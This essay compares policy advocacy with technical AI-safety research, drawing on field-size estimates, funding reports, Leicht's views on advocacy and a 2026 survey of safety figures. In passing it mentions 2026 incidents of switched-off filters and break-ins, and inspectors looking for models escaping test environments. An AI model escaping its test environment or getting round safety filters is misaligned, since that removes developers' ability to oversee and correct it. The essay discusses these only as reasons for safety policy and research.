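Some people who work on policy argue that political will is now scarcer than knowledge. On this view, developers already know of many precautions they don't take, and competition gives them a reason not to, so governments have to require them. But many officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so officials need to hear the case several times from people who don't all work together. This takes long enough that it has to start before a crisis, and an alarming incident will lead a government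 to act only if officials already understand what it means and have a proposal ready.

The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. Stricter rules could have prevented lapses such as Anthropic's switched-off filters without any new discovery. But they wouldn't have revealed how Mythos 5 would reason, and more political will wouldn't have solved that problem unless it had also led to funding for research.

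Supporters of the argument can reply that applying today's precautions will reveal where they fail. If every developer had to report incidents and defend a safety case, researchers would learn sooner which faults existing methods miss. That is a good reason to require reporting, even for someone who expects existing methods to be inadequate. It is a weaker reason to move researchers into advocacy, because someone still has to invent better methods.

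Carlsmith agrees that widespread political will is the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint, and supports efforts to inform people around the world. But he disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to almost entirely abandon technical work. He thinks even people who expect alignment to be difficult should try hard to learn how to make AI systems safe, especially systems that could do alignment research. He works at Anthropic, which does such research, though he writes in a personal capacity.

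His view fits his doubts about how long restraint could last. If a pause might collapse after a few years, its main benefit is the research people do in the meantime.

AI labour may change the balance between the two fields. Carlsmith points out that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so it is probably harder than research to speed up with large amounts of automated work. He expects AI to help with politics too, but within limits. For example, a thousand copies of a system can test a thousand training methods overnight, but they can't build trust between two governments that quickly.

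At the hourly rates that Chen and colleagues give, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of automated research or fewer than 7,000 hours of human research. For faults that people know how to measure, donors can therefore get far more research per dollar than before, while human researchers add less by doing the same work. That favours funding research while moving some researchers into policy or onto problems that nobody can yet measure. Time also becomes more valuable, because even automated researchers need enough of it before the next system arrives.

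### The limits of advocacy

More advocacy won't necessarily create political will where it is scarce. Leicht thought in 2025 that the advocacy methods that worked in 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts, who could explain the technology and its dangers together. Safety advocates reached Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, this way, and his government set up the first AI safety institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. By 2025 many politicians believed they already understood AI, and they could look up which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation.

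Advocates also lacked the usual ways of making politicians care. Leicht notes that people tell pollsters they support AI safety rules but rank the subject far from the top of their concerns. In the United States, Republicans were hostile to safety because it was associated with the Democrats, but the association was too weak for Democrats to campaign on it. Leicht warns that renaming the movement's demands "AI security" will help only if the demands have changed, because people who work on policy will recognise the old ones.

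He also warns against "poisoned" victories. If safety advocates back a sprawling state bill that drives away a few start-ups, or join a campaign against data centres for environmental reasons, their opponents can blame them for every unpopular result, which would make it harder to win the laws that matter most. A small law can therefore raise expected risk overall if it makes a large one less likely. Suppose that a state law removes one point of risk but lowers the chance of a national law that would remove 30 points from 20% to 15%. The expected reduction from the national law falls by 1.5 points, which is more than the state law removes.

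Later events partly contradict Leicht's view that state laws were very unlikely to influence what happens at the frontier. OpenAI has since adopted some of SB 53's language and asked Congress to build on the states' laws. The state laws seem to have helped the case for a larger federal law, at least with OpenAI, though their effect on training is unknown.

Leicht was right not to count on a disaster to create support. He argued that AI might go well until the first serious accident, which could be catastrophic. Campaigners can try to use warnings like the break-ins of 2026, but they can't rely on getting another.

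Advocates also face organised opposition, which researchers mostly don't. Nvidia opposed compulsory location checks on its chips, and OpenAI supported a bill to shield developers from liability. An extra campaigner may only cancel out an extra lobbyist. That could still be worth doing, because the lobbyist would otherwise win, but it makes the campaigner's effect hard to see.

### How many people and how much money?

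An extra person usually adds more to a small field than to a crowded one, because the best opportunities are still available. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety that year, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work grew faster over the same period, from the equivalent of about 100 full-time people to about 500.

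If what a newcomer adds is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field, a newcomer in 2022 would have added three times as much to non-technical work as to technical work. By 2025, a newcomer would have added only 1.2 times as much. People who still think of policy as the neglected field may be relying on old numbers.

The figure of 500 may be too high, though. Someone at CFI, which the analysis counts as 25 full-time workers, commented that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant to the governance of very powerful AI. If half of the 500 work on something else, the advantage of non-technical work goes back up to 2.4 times. The total also doesn't show how many of these people talk to legislators and how many write reports for others in the field.

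Funding figures are less useful because nobody has published a recent split between the two fields. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's history based on one person's dataset, reports $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023. Governance had received $0.4 million in 2018. These totals include only grants listed individually in the dataset, so the true amounts were higher.

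Spending has since grown so much that the old split may no longer hold. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The article gives no comparable figure for policy.

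Other funders are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 of them, and its figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin doesn't divide the money between technical work and policy either. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, but by November it hadn't published a list of the grants.

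The source of funding matters more for policy than for research. Companies and governments will pay for alignment research, as they have through Britain's Alignment Project, but a company has little reason to fund a campaign for a law that would slow it down. A policy group that takes a developer's money also loses credibility. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October that by default it would keep no stake in the AI companies it invests in, so that its policy funding would stay independent. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they were closing it partly because its parent organisation made it difficult to fund policy-related work. Independent donors may therefore add more in policy, even if the two fields receive similar total funding.

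Some spending helps both policy and technical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another before they deploy systems. The inspectors would look for security problems such as models escaping from test environments. They would need technical skill, and the companies would need an agreement to let them in.

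### What people in the field want more of

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25%.

The survey's respondents each chose up to three kinds of work, from a list of 14, that they thought should get significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

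Respondents appear to strongly support policy, but many may have wanted more policy work to stop powerful humans, which is a different aim from making developers align their systems. They also rated whether people working on threats to humanity's survival should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

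Answers also depended on how soon people expected AI that could automate more than 90% of today's jobs. Those who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

The sample was small and far from random. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that memos many attendees read beforehand had promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous, because some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. Everyone answered before the break-ins that developers disclosed in July, which might have changed their minds about misalignment. The survey is decent evidence that this group thought technical research was relatively well supplied,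 but weak evidence about whether the group was right.

### Choosing between them

The choice between policy and technical work depends mainly on what would stop the next dangerous system from being aligned. If its developer knows how to align it but won't take the time, a rule that makes the developer wait would help more than research. If the developer is willing to wait but doesn't know how to align it, the next unit of effort should go to research. If misleading tests have convinced the developer that the work is finished, better tests would help, whether an engineer or a regulator runs them. Different developers may need different things, and the least careful one often matters most.

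Timing can matter more than which field is generally more valuable. When a bill is a few votes short, it may be worth quickly shifting effort to policy, because the same effort would achieve almost nothing a month after the vote. Research has deadlines too, since a technique is too late if it arrives after developers have built the dangerous system, but nobody knows when those deadlines are.

Evidence about how hard alignment is should also affect what people work on or fund. If promising techniques keep failing on more capable systems, more of the next effort should go to making a halt possible. If automated researchers start to fix faults that nobody knew how to test for, research funding will achieve more, and a human researcher may do more good by helping to secure time for that automated work. If developers respond to each safety advance by building a more ambitious system, a donor should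 fund research together with work to limit capability, or look for research that won't speed up a release.

For an individual, skill may settle the question. Suppose a good interpretability researcher is considering a move into advocacy. On the staffing figures above, an extra person adds between 1.2 and 2.4 times as much to non-technical work as to technical work. If that is the only reason to move, she would have to be at least 83% as effective in advocacy as in research to contribute as much as before on the lower figure, or 42% on the higher. A researcher who dislikes meetings and has never spoken to a legislator probably wouldn't be that effective for years. A graduate who hasn't specialised yet has much less to lose by choosing policy.
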